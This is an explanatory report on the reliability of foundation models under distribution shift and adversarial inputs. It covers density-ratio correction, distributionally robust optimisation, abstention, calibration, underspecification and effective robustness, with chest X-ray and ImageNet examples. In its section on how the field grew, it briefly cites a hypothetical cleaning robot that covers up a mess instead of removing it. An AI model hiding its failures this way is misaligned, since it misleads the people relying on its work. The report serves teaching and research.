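# Reliability of foundation models under distribution shift, adversarial inputs and unfamiliar data

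## What reliability means and how test and use can differ

The reliability of a machine learning model is how consistently it works as intended across the conditions in which it is used, including how well it signals when it will not. Developers mostly judge a model by testing it on examples with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The score is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar examples. In use, though, the model may be given data from different patients, text that is worded differently, or inputs that people have designed to make it fail.

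In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained an image classifier on chest X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and ran it on X-rays from Stanford. The classifier scores each scan for each possible finding and flags the finding if the score passes a threshold that the researchers tuned on NIH data. At the NIH, it flagged edema (fluid in the lungs) in 42% of the scans that showed it. At Stanford, with the same threshold, it flagged edema in one of 121 such scans. Scans with edema still tended to score higher than scans without it, but the threshold was too high for the Stanford scans. A hospital that bought the system based on the NIH figures could not have foreseen this.

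### Foundation models

That classifier did one narrow job. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to many tasks. The initial training, called pretraining, usually needs no human labels. A language model, for example, learns by predicting words in a very large body of text. Adaptation can mean further training on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning) or just a written instruction (a prompt). The language models behind chatbots are foundation models, and so are many of the image models that researchers are testing on medical scans.

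Products that share a foundation model also share its flaws, as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out. Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as new to the model. They give the example of a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. It pretrains on images from the whole world, fine-tunes on labelled examples from Nigeria, and then goes to work in Malawi. Images of Malawi are new relative to the fine-tuning data but not relative to the pretraining data. (For a model that has trained on much of the web, it can be hard to say what is new at all.)

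Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, borrowed the word "reliability" from engineering and defined it as working consistently across real-world settings. They also expected a reliable model to adapt quickly to new data. Quick adaptation is useful, but a model can be dependable without it, so the definition at the top leaves it out.

### What a test score estimates

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Since a model can partly memorise those examples, developers score it on a test set of examples held back from training. Using that score to predict performance in use assumes that test examples and future examples come independently from the same distribution, so that every kind of case is as common in use as in the test. Statisticians call such examples "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.

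Some notation makes the assumption easier to see. Let x be an input, such as a scan, y the right answer, and f(x) the model's answer. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad an answer is; the simplest one is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A distribution P fixes how probable each pair of input and answer is. The expected loss of the model under P is

L(f; P) = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

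which is the average loss over all possible pairs, with each pair counting in proportion to its probability under P. With the simplest loss, this is just the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has all the pairs, but the average over a test set from P approximates it, and the approximation improves as the test set grows. If the model's use follows some other distribution Q, the number that matters is L(f; Q), and collecting more test examples from P does not bring anyone closer to it.

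The gap can be large when a model succeeds under P for reasons that do not hold under Q. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, against roughly 1% at the NIH, and a network could tell the two hospitals' scans apart more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking scans by hospital alone therefore put a scan with pneumonia above one without it about 86% of the time (counting ties as half). A network trained on scans from both hospitals ranked such pairs correctly 93% of the time on new scans from those two hospitals and 82% of the time on scans from Indiana.

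To check the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored higher on new scans from those two hospitals but not on scans from Indiana.

Foundation models still have this problem. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten models for microscope images of tissue and found that the internal representations of all ten strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. However, performance does not always fall much at a new hospital. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), classifiers that started from recent pretrained image models lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points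 on a ranking measure at other institutions. This result is reassuring only about ranking. As the edema case shows, a model can still rank cases well when its decision threshold no longer works.

### The density ratio

Sometimes it is possible to correct a test score for a new setting without collecting new answers. Suppose that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input does not. Write p(x) for how likely an input is in the test data and q(x) for how likely it is in use. The density ratio is

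w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

An input with w(x) = 3 is three times as likely in use as in the test. The expected loss in use is then a weighted average over the test distribution:

L(f; Q) = E_P[ w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y) ].

This is because the expected loss under Q is a sum over inputs of each loss multiplied by q(x). Since q(x) equals p(x)·w(x), the sum is also the average under P of each loss multiplied by w(x). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the use of this identity for shifted data to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

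In the X-ray data, the beam entered from the patient's back in 62% of the NIH test scans, the usual position for someone who can stand. In the other 38% it entered from the front, which is common for patients in bed. Among the Stanford scans with a recorded view, the shares were 16% and 84%. Dividing the Stanford share by the NIH share gives a density ratio of about 0.26 for back-entry scans and 2.2 for front-entry scans. Suppose (these error rates are invented) that a model errs on 10% of back-entry scans and 20% of front-entry ones. Its error rate on the NIH test is 13.8%. Weighting each group by its ratio gives 18.4%, the expected error rate at Stanford if only the view differs.

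The method fails when an input can occur in use but never in the test data, because the input's ratio is then infinite, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out. For instance, no weighting of adult X-rays will give the error rate on children, so researchers have to test models directly on children's X-rays, as in the comparison of eight models in *From Adults to Children* (2026).

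The weight w(x) is also not known in advance. A common way to estimate it is to train a second classifier to tell test inputs from inputs in use, then convert its output into a ratio. This requires inputs from the new setting but not their correct answers. Kimura and Hino note that the estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart. A handful of examples with huge weights can then dominate the average. Practitioners often shrink or cap the weights, which adds some bias but makes the result steadier.

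Some data can't be corrected this way. The chapter describes a startup its authors advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had blood samples from patients, but its healthy comparison group was university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by differences in age, diet or hormone levels. The startup's advisers had to explain that this had little to do with the disease and that standard corrections were unlikely to help.

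### Three kinds of natural shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of data a model was trained or tested on and the distribution it receives in use. Tran and colleagues illustrate three kinds with a classifier trained on photographs of dogs.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, the dog classifier might be given a drawing of a dog. A drawn terrier is still a terrier, so the model could in principle classify it correctly. But if the test set contained no drawings, the density ratio for drawings is infinite, and the test score gives no information about the model's accuracy on them.

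Under subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in different proportions. For example, the dog classifier was trained on all breeds but is now used only on terriers. If terriers were a tenth of the test photographs, w(x) is 10 for terriers and 0 for every other breed, and the expected loss in use is the error rate on terriers. This can be far from the overall error rate. A model with 95% accuracy across all breeds could misclassify half of the terriers and no other dogs. The developer can measure the error rate on terriers with the existing test set if it has enough terriers and breed labels.

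Under semantic shift, the model receives inputs from classes it has no label for. If the dog classifier is given a picture of a coyote, every answer it can give is wrong. Neither weighting nor better accuracy on dogs can help. The best result is for the model, or a separate check, to flag the input.

Real changes of setting mix several kinds of shift. The share of test scans with edema was 2% at the NIH and 17% at Stanford. A change in how often each answer occurs is called label shift if each condition still looks the same. The scans were also labeled differently. Software extracted the NIH labels from written radiology reports, while panels of radiologists agreed on the Stanford labels. Some scans may therefore count as edema under one procedure but not the other. That would be concept shift, a change in the right answer for the same input.

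Concept shift is hard for any general theory to handle. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same. No method that uses only the pictures could detect the change. Any guarantee about shifted data therefore depends on an assumption about what has stayed fixed.

Authors do not use these names consistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for any change in the relation between inputs and answers, including concept shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term for a change in incidental features while the underlying task stays the same, which is close to what most others call covariate shift.

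An adversarial input, unlike the inputs in these cases, is one that somebody has chosen to cause an error, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter. Expected loss is a poor guide here because it weights each failure by how often it occurs. If a classifier fails on one photograph in a million, ordinary users will rarely encounter the problem, but an opponent who finds that photograph can send it every time. Reliability then depends on how the model does on the worst input an opponent could find. The boundary with natural shift is not always clear. The same chapter describes a lender whose model links Oxford shoes to higher repayment rates than sneakers. Once applicants learn this, they all wear Oxfords. They are choosing their inputs with the model in mind, though they are not attacking it.

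### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in two senses. The wide sense covers any data from a distribution other than the reference one, including both the drawing and the coyote. The narrow sense covers only inputs from unknown classes, such as the coyote. Tran and colleagues note that earlier work on "OOD detection" often meant the narrow sense and that later work has moved to the wide one. Some researchers still use the narrow sense, though. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), for instance, is a dataset of new classes that minimizes other changes.

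If a detector raises an alarm at a drawing of a terrier that the classifier would have labelled correctly, the alarm is false under the narrow sense and a success under the wide sense. Alarms for unfamiliar objects and for changed conditions can both be useful. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that should flag a bicycle if it has no concept of one, and should also flag night-time, when the objects are familiar but the system is likely to do worse. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal worry that people will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only for limited cases.

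From here on, this report uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in the wide sense, which includes inputs from unknown classes. OOD detection means flagging inputs unlike those a model was trained on or approved for. "In-distribution" means from the same distribution as the reference data. Neither term means much until the reference data are specified, and with a foundation model, several datasets could serve as the reference.

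### Terms for how well a model does

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so it depends on the mix of cases. A model that never reported edema would be useless for detecting it, yet it would be 98% accurate on edema at the NIH and 83% accurate at Stanford.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

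Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Medical papers instead use AUROC to compare patients who have a condition with patients who don't. By this measure, the edema classifier kept an AUROC above 0.82 at Stanford while it missed nearly every case.

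Abstention means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The usefulness of this method depends on discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and on whether the threshold still suits the data.

An audit is a structured examination of a model or its developer, by the developer or an outsider, that supports a claim about how the model behaves in use. Such a claim needs to state the conditions it applies to. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, audited four models that match X-rays to text descriptions, using them to screen for tuberculosis. For each result, they recorded the model, the wording of the prompt, the group of patients, who counted as a negative case, how common the disease was, the threshold and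 the measure. When they replaced healthy people in the comparison group with people who had other illnesses, the AUROC of every model fell by 0.075 to 0.306, although the tuberculosis scans were the same. They also set thresholds to catch 95% of tuberculosis cases in one dataset and applied them unchanged to four others. The 95% detection rate held in four of the sixteen pairings of model and dataset.

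## Why robustness, calibration and auditing came to be studied together

To audit the tuberculosis models, Akhtar and colleagues had to consider rankings, thresholds and the mix of patients together. For a long time, researchers mostly worked on such problems separately, with some studying accuracy when the data change, some studying inputs that attackers design, and some studying whether a model's confidence can be trusted. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes most of the related theory as covering either abstention or distribution shift, but not both. Tran and colleagues made a similar complaint about experimental work, where methods for recognising unknown classes often made models worse at other tasks and nobody knew how far progress on one task carried over to the rest.

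These subjects have since moved closer together, partly for mathematical reasons and partly because users feel the combined effect of these weaknesses.

### One formula for several kinds of robustness

Ordinary training looks for a model with a low expected loss under one distribution, P. Suppose instead that a developer doesn't know which distribution the model will face, but can describe a set of plausible ones. Call the set U. A cautious developer can look for the model that does best under the worst distribution in U:

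min_f max_{Q in U} L(f; Q).

For each candidate model f, the inner part finds the distribution in U that gives f its highest expected loss. The outer part then picks the model with the lowest such loss. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf about how much stock a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand should order.

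If U contains only P, the inner part has nothing to choose from, and the formula shrinks to

min_f L(f; P),

which is ordinary training. (In practice, developers use the average loss on the training examples as a stand-in for L(f; P).)

Now suppose that the data consist of several groups, such as breeds of dog, and that U contains every possible mixture of them. Write P_g for the distribution of inputs and answers within group g, and q_g for that group's share of the mixture. The shares add up to 1, and the expected loss under a mixture Q is

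L(f; Q) = Σ_g q_g · L(f; P_g).

This is a weighted average of the groups' losses. It can't be higher than the highest of them, and it equals the highest when that group's share is 1. Therefore

max_{Q in U} L(f; Q) = max_g L(f; P_g).

Minimising the worst-case loss over all mixtures of groups is the same as minimising the loss on the worst group, so this choice of U gives robustness to subpopulation shift. The developer has to know what the groups are, but not their proportions in deployment, which are needed to correct a test score with density ratios.

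In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on photographs of birds that they had placed on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a network classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird type and background on which it did worst.

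Training for the worst group raised that figure to 76.9%. On a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, it left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%. The networks were large enough to fit every training image almost perfectly, so the training loss was already close to zero in every group and could hardly be reduced further. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which kept the networks from fitting the training images perfectly. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on the birds and 86.7% on the celebrities. The penalty did not help without worst-group training, since ordinary training with the same kind of penalty got only 21.3% of the worst group of birds right.

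Mixtures of groups contain only the kinds of input that were already in the training data. To include new inputs, U can instead contain every distribution within a certain distance of P. One way to define this distance treats a distribution as sand spread over all the possible inputs, with more sand where inputs are more likely. The distance from P to Q then depends on how far the sand has to move to turn P into Q. If U is a transport ball of radius r, it contains every distribution that results from moving each grain of P no further than r, without changing the right answer that goes with it. For images, "no further than r" might mean that no pixel changes in brightness by more than r.

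The worst distribution in the ball is easy to describe. It moves each input to whichever point within reach gives the model the highest loss. No other distribution in U can do more damage, because none can move any input further. So

max_{Q in U} L(f; Q) = E_P[ max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r} ℓ(f(x′), y) ],

where x′ is the altered input. Kuhn and colleagues give a full proof, under some technical conditions. The right-hand side is the average loss when an opponent may alter every input by up to r. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to mislead it, tries to minimise exactly this quantity. If r is 0, the opponent can change nothing and the formula is ordinary training again.

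The same formula therefore covers ordinary accuracy, robustness to a new mix of groups and robustness to small attacks, with only U changing, but it doesn't make any of them easy. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) used a related ball that limits the average movement. This let them calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss, but their efficient method works only for small to moderate movement. A small ball around the NIH X-rays probably wouldn't include the Stanford ones, which differ in much more than slight changes of brightness. A ball large enough to include them would also include many images that no hospital will produce. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, training against implausible distributions can make a model overly pessimistic.

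### What the formula leaves out

U should exclude some distributions. If it included all of them, one would contain only a single photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Every imperfect classifier would then have a worst-case error rate of 100%, and we couldn't use the formula to tell which of them were better.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument and points out that it also applies without an attacker. A system that learned from lung scans taken before 2019 could suddenly receive many similar scans of patients with COVID-19 and get them all wrong. For inputs far from anything in the training data, there may be no way to work out the right answer. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) states that the general problem is unsolvable without assumptions about the task. The choice of U is one such assumption, and the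 developer needs some other protection in case it is wrong.

One protection is to let the model abstain, and Goldwasser and colleagues designed an algorithm that decides when it should, using labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new inputs. The algorithm trains a classifier in the usual way, then searches for a second classifier that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs. Both fit the training data, so those data can't show which one is right, and the algorithm abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

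For families of classifiers that aren't too flexible, they prove that, with high probability, this keeps down both the share of new inputs that the system answers wrongly and the share of inputs from the training distribution that it declines to answer. There can't be a fixed limit on how many new inputs it declines, because sometimes declining nearly all of them is the right thing to do. In one experiment, they trained on lower-case handwritten letters and then mixed in capitals. A version of the algorithm stayed accurate on the letters it answered, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

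Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that accepts or rejects a whole new setting instead of single inputs, which is closer to an audit. The learner receives labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled inputs from the new one. If it accepts, it supplies a classifier whose error in the new setting is, with high probability, below a stated limit. They also require it to accept, with high probability, when the two sets of inputs follow the same distribution, so that it cannot simply reject everything. One of their methods compares summary statistics, such as the averages of the features and of their products, and rejects if these differ too much.

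The guarantee gets weaker if the right answers may also have changed. It then depends on λ, the lowest sum of error rates in the old and new settings that any single classifier in the family can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this dependence. If the labels "cat" and "dog" swap, for example, a classifier that was right 90% of the time is now wrong 90% of the time. Every classifier's two error rates add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the guarantee is worthless. Unlabelled inputs can't reveal the swap, so somebody has to collect correct answers in the new setting and compare them with the model's, which is a large part of what an auditor does.

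Most of these results are for simple families of models, such as linear classifiers and decision trees, with training data that follow a convenient distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends them to neural networks, but this is still far from a certificate for a large language model. The theory does show why a model trained for robustness still needs to be able to abstain, and why the answers it does give still need checking.

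### Errors that nobody flags

The practical argument needs only a multiplication. Suppose that a system flags some of its answers as doubtful and a person reviews those. The errors that get past the reviewer are the ones without a flag:

unflagged errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors flagged).

Here is an illustration with invented figures.

| | Error rate | Share of errors flagged | Unflagged errors, as a share of all answers |
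|---|---|---|---|
| Before a shift | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| After a shift | 30% | 40% | 18% |

The error rate has tripled, but the number of unflagged errors has gone up sixfold. This is because the share of errors without a flag has also doubled, from 30% to 60%. A team that tracked only accuracy, and assumed that flagging still worked as before, would have predicted 9% unflagged errors. A team that tracked only flagging would have predicted 6%. (The table omits one cost. A system could flag every answer and have no unflagged errors, but it would save the reviewer no work, so it also matters how many correct answers get a flag.)

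Accuracy and calibration are likely to get worse together, since a model's confidence comes from the same training as its answers. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings that does badly on noisy speech and is often highly confident in its mistakes. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, link the same problem to hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Foundation models often fail to recognise unfamiliar data as unfamiliar and give overconfident answers.

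A hospital using the system in the table would find it hard to tell that it had moved from the first row to the second. It would probably see more flags, since flagged errors have risen from 7% of answers to 12%. But it couldn't tell from the flags alone how many errors went unflagged. To estimate that, someone would have to check a sample of the answers the system did not flag.

### Models that tie on the test

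Another reason to measure these properties together is that a good test score doesn't determine how a model will behave in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models, which developers often treat as interchangeable, can behave very differently in use. The paper gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, predictions from health records, and genomics.

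The pneumonia networks, for example, could score well by recognising the disease, the hospital, or some blend of the two. If different blends score equally well on the test, which one a network learns may depend on the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the training examples. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a shorter account of the same work, notes that a model's behaviour in use can vary even between training runs.

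To expose such differences, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in small choices, such as the random seed, and then gave them stress tests. Some tests compare a model's results across groups of cases, some use data from a shifted distribution, and some change one feature of an input, such as a name in a sentence, to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

It's less clear how far this problem affects the pretraining of language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was mostly similar across seeds, though a few runs were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the next word. Their predictions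 became more similar early in training and then diverged. The predictions of larger models later converged again, but those of the smallest never did. Agreement was also weaker on rare words than on common ones. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to the seed, but models that agree on typical text could still differ on unusual text, where reliability is most in doubt.

Fine-tuning can bring the differences back. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two models that are each right 60% of the time but give the same answer only 20% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that is the lowest agreement possible for two such models. Yang and colleagues also cite research arguing that fine-tuned models with the same test loss can behave very differently on real tasks.

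Developers need to test robustness and confidence separately, because accuracy on the original data doesn't measure either. An auditor's results from one training run also may not hold for the next, even if the two versions score the same on the usual benchmark.

### How the grouping took shape

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was an early attempt to list some of these concerns together. Amodei and colleagues described five problems that could lead to accidents, meaning harm the designers didn't intend, and left security to others. Four of the problems are about an AI system's goals or its behaviour while learning. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, or cover up a mess instead of removing it. The fifth is distribution shift. Methods the robot learned in an office, for instance, might be dangerous in a factory. Amodei and colleagues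 were especially concerned about bad decisions that are "silent", so they were already treating failure and the lack of any warning as one problem.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), added attackers to the discussion. It groups research problems under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness covers both rare natural events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring covers detecting unusual inputs and making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy.

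Both of these were research agendas. Tran and colleagues turned part of the subject into a set of measurements in 2022, with their project Plex. They divided reliability into three areas and ten types of task:

- Under uncertainty, they tested calibration, selective prediction, the recognition of unknown classes, and whether a model's confidence reflects disagreement among human labellers.
- Under robust generalisation, they tested accuracy on familiar data, under covariate shift and under subpopulation shift.
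- Under adaptation, they tested learning from a few examples, choosing which examples to learn from, and confidence after learning from only a few.

The evaluation used 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for out-of-distribution tests. None of the ten task types involves a deliberate attack, so in this respect Plex was narrower than the previous year's agenda.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford released later in 2022, started from what people might want to know about a language model. It scored 30 models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. To measure robustness, it altered each input in several ways, such as adding typing errors, and counted the model's worst result. This applies the worst-case formula to a short list of changes instead of a transport ball. Before HELM, developers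 had tested their models on such different tasks that the results were hard to compare. The Stanford researchers ran the same tests on many companies' models, which was also close to an outside audit.

The survey by Yang and colleagues is much wider, with nine headings: bias and fairness, alignment, security, privacy, hallucination, uncertainty, distribution shift, explainability, and the detection of AI-generated content. Yang and colleagues define reliability as performing the intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly. They place security under "responsibility", a separate category for ethical and social values. A model's failure under attack is therefore a reliability problem in Hendrycks and colleagues' list but a responsibility problem in this survey.

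Conference organisers have also adopted this grouping. The description of ICLR's *Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2024) referred broadly to models that are trustworthy, robust and aligned with human values. AAAI's *AIR-FM* workshop (2026) more specifically invited research on domain shifts, adversarial inputs, calibration, the prediction of unreliable outputs, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems, so that researchers can use methods from one field in the other.

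The merger is far from complete. Yang and colleagues list 15 earlier surveys and mark the topics each covers at length. Only two are marked for distribution shift, and only one for both shift and uncertainty. They warn that the marks are approximate, but the gap in coverage is large. Auditing isn't a main heading in any of the lists above, perhaps because it is a way of checking a model's properties rather than a property itself.

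### One model with many uses

Foundation models strengthened the case for studying these properties together. A team that builds a classifier for one hospital can find out what tends to go wrong there and choose a method to address it. The developer of a foundation model doesn't know most of its uses in advance, and other companies will adapt the model, flaws included, to tasks the developer has never tested.

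Tran and colleagues wanted a model to do well on all their tasks without special tuning for each one. They built two versions of Plex, one for images and one for text, on top of existing pretrained models. The versions had up to 1 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, but they achieved the best results yet on many of the 40 datasets, often beating models that specialised in a single task. This suggested that a developer could improve several reliability properties at once.

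Chatbots also make the old research areas harder to separate. A slightly reworded question, a question about something missing from the model's training data and a deliberate attack all arrive through the same text box, and the model cannot reliably distinguish them. A group at Princeton has since proposed a similar set of measures for agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps.

### Is reliability one thing?

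A sceptic could object that "reliability" groups unlike properties. Accuracy after a natural shift is an average, while robustness to attack concerns the worst case. Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its answers are useless.

Progress on one property also doesn't guarantee progress on another. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* presents algorithms that aren't robust to small changes in an input, although they may abstain on the altered inputs. Yang and colleagues note that adversarial training can make a model less fair, because the features it learns to defend against may matter more for some groups of people than for others. Because the word "reliable" covers all of these properties,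 it is easy to test a model for one of them and then advertise it as reliable.

These differences are a reason not to reduce reliability to one score or one cause. The properties are still worth measuring together, because the number of errors that reach a user depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its errors are flagged, whether or not the two fail for the same reason.

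## Accuracy when the data change naturally

Much of the evidence on accuracy under natural shift comes from image classifiers. Many experiments use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labeled with 1,000 kinds of object. Other groups have since built new test sets with the same labels. One of these, ImageNetV2, follows the original collection procedure as closely as possible. People do about as well on the new photographs as on the old, but most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy.

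Researchers call a shift like this "natural" because nobody has altered the images. If they edit existing images, for instance by adding blur or noise, they call the shift "synthetic".

### Accuracy on the line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the original test. On ImageNetV2, all 78 models with ordinary training did worse on the new photographs, but their points fell almost exactly on a line, so a model's original score predicted its new score almost perfectly.

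This makes it easy to mistake a generally better model for a more robust one. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A gets 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with only 5 for A.

To separate the two effects, they ask how accurate a model is compared with what its original score would predict. Write acc₁(f) for model f's accuracy on the original test, acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted data, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with original accuracy x. The effective robustness of f is

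ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

which is the model's height above the line. An ordinary model has a ρ of about 0.

The line is straight only on rescaled axes. Taori and colleagues used the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 (four right answers for each wrong one), and a model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9. The fitted line has the form

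logit β(x) = a + b · logit(x).

Suppose that b is 1 and a is −ln 2 for some shift, so the shift halves the odds. These values are invented, but the resulting drop is only a little larger than the one on ImageNetV2. Model A's odds should fall from 4 to 2, or 66.7% accuracy. It gets 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. Model B's odds should fall from 9 to 4.5, or 81.8% accuracy. It gets 76%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points. Comparing the raw drops would not be entirely fair either, because the line predicts a smaller drop for the more accurate model (8.2 points instead of 13.3).

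High effective robustness isn't enough to make a model useful, because a technique can lift it above the line while making it less accurate on both tests. On one test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist attacks were 6.7 points above the line on average, but such training often lowered accuracy on the shifted frames. Effective robustness also measures only accuracy, so a model far above the line can still be badly calibrated.

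Most techniques that Taori and colleagues tested gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, including many that helped with synthetic ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this didn't always work. Among the more accurate models, the best ones trained on extra data were only one or two percentage points above the line, and a model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

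In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models and found the same pattern in other data, including small photographs of animals and vehicles, satellite images, and a task that involves estimating the position of household objects after the lighting and textures change. Older methods such as nearest neighbours often fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved a model along the line but not above it.

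Nobody has a general explanation for this regularity. The standard theory only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, based on how different the two distributions are, so models with equal original accuracy could still perform very differently on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the training labels, combined with irrelevant input features, can be enough to reverse the relation, making models with higher original accuracy less accurate on shifted data. A developer therefore has to check that the line holds for the shift in question, which requires some labelled data from the new setting and several models to compare.

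### CLIP

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image model that was well above the line on several natural shifts. It consists of one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them, so that matching images and texts would get similar numbers. To classify a photograph, a user gives CLIP a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model has had no training on labelled examples for the task.

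*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compared the best CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet. The two models had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% |
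| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions of objects | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled an earlier network | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The most dramatic result, on ImageNet-A, exaggerates the difference between the models. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the ResNet-101 is a larger network of the same design, so it was likely to fail on many of them. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 did little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among models more accurate than the ResNet-50. This selection effect does not explain the 51-point gain on ImageNet-R.

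OpenAI's *CLIP*, a shorter account of the same work, suggests that conventional models do well on benchmarks the way a student might do well in an exam by studying only past papers. CLIP was not trained specifically for ImageNet, so its score there was a better guide to its performance elsewhere.

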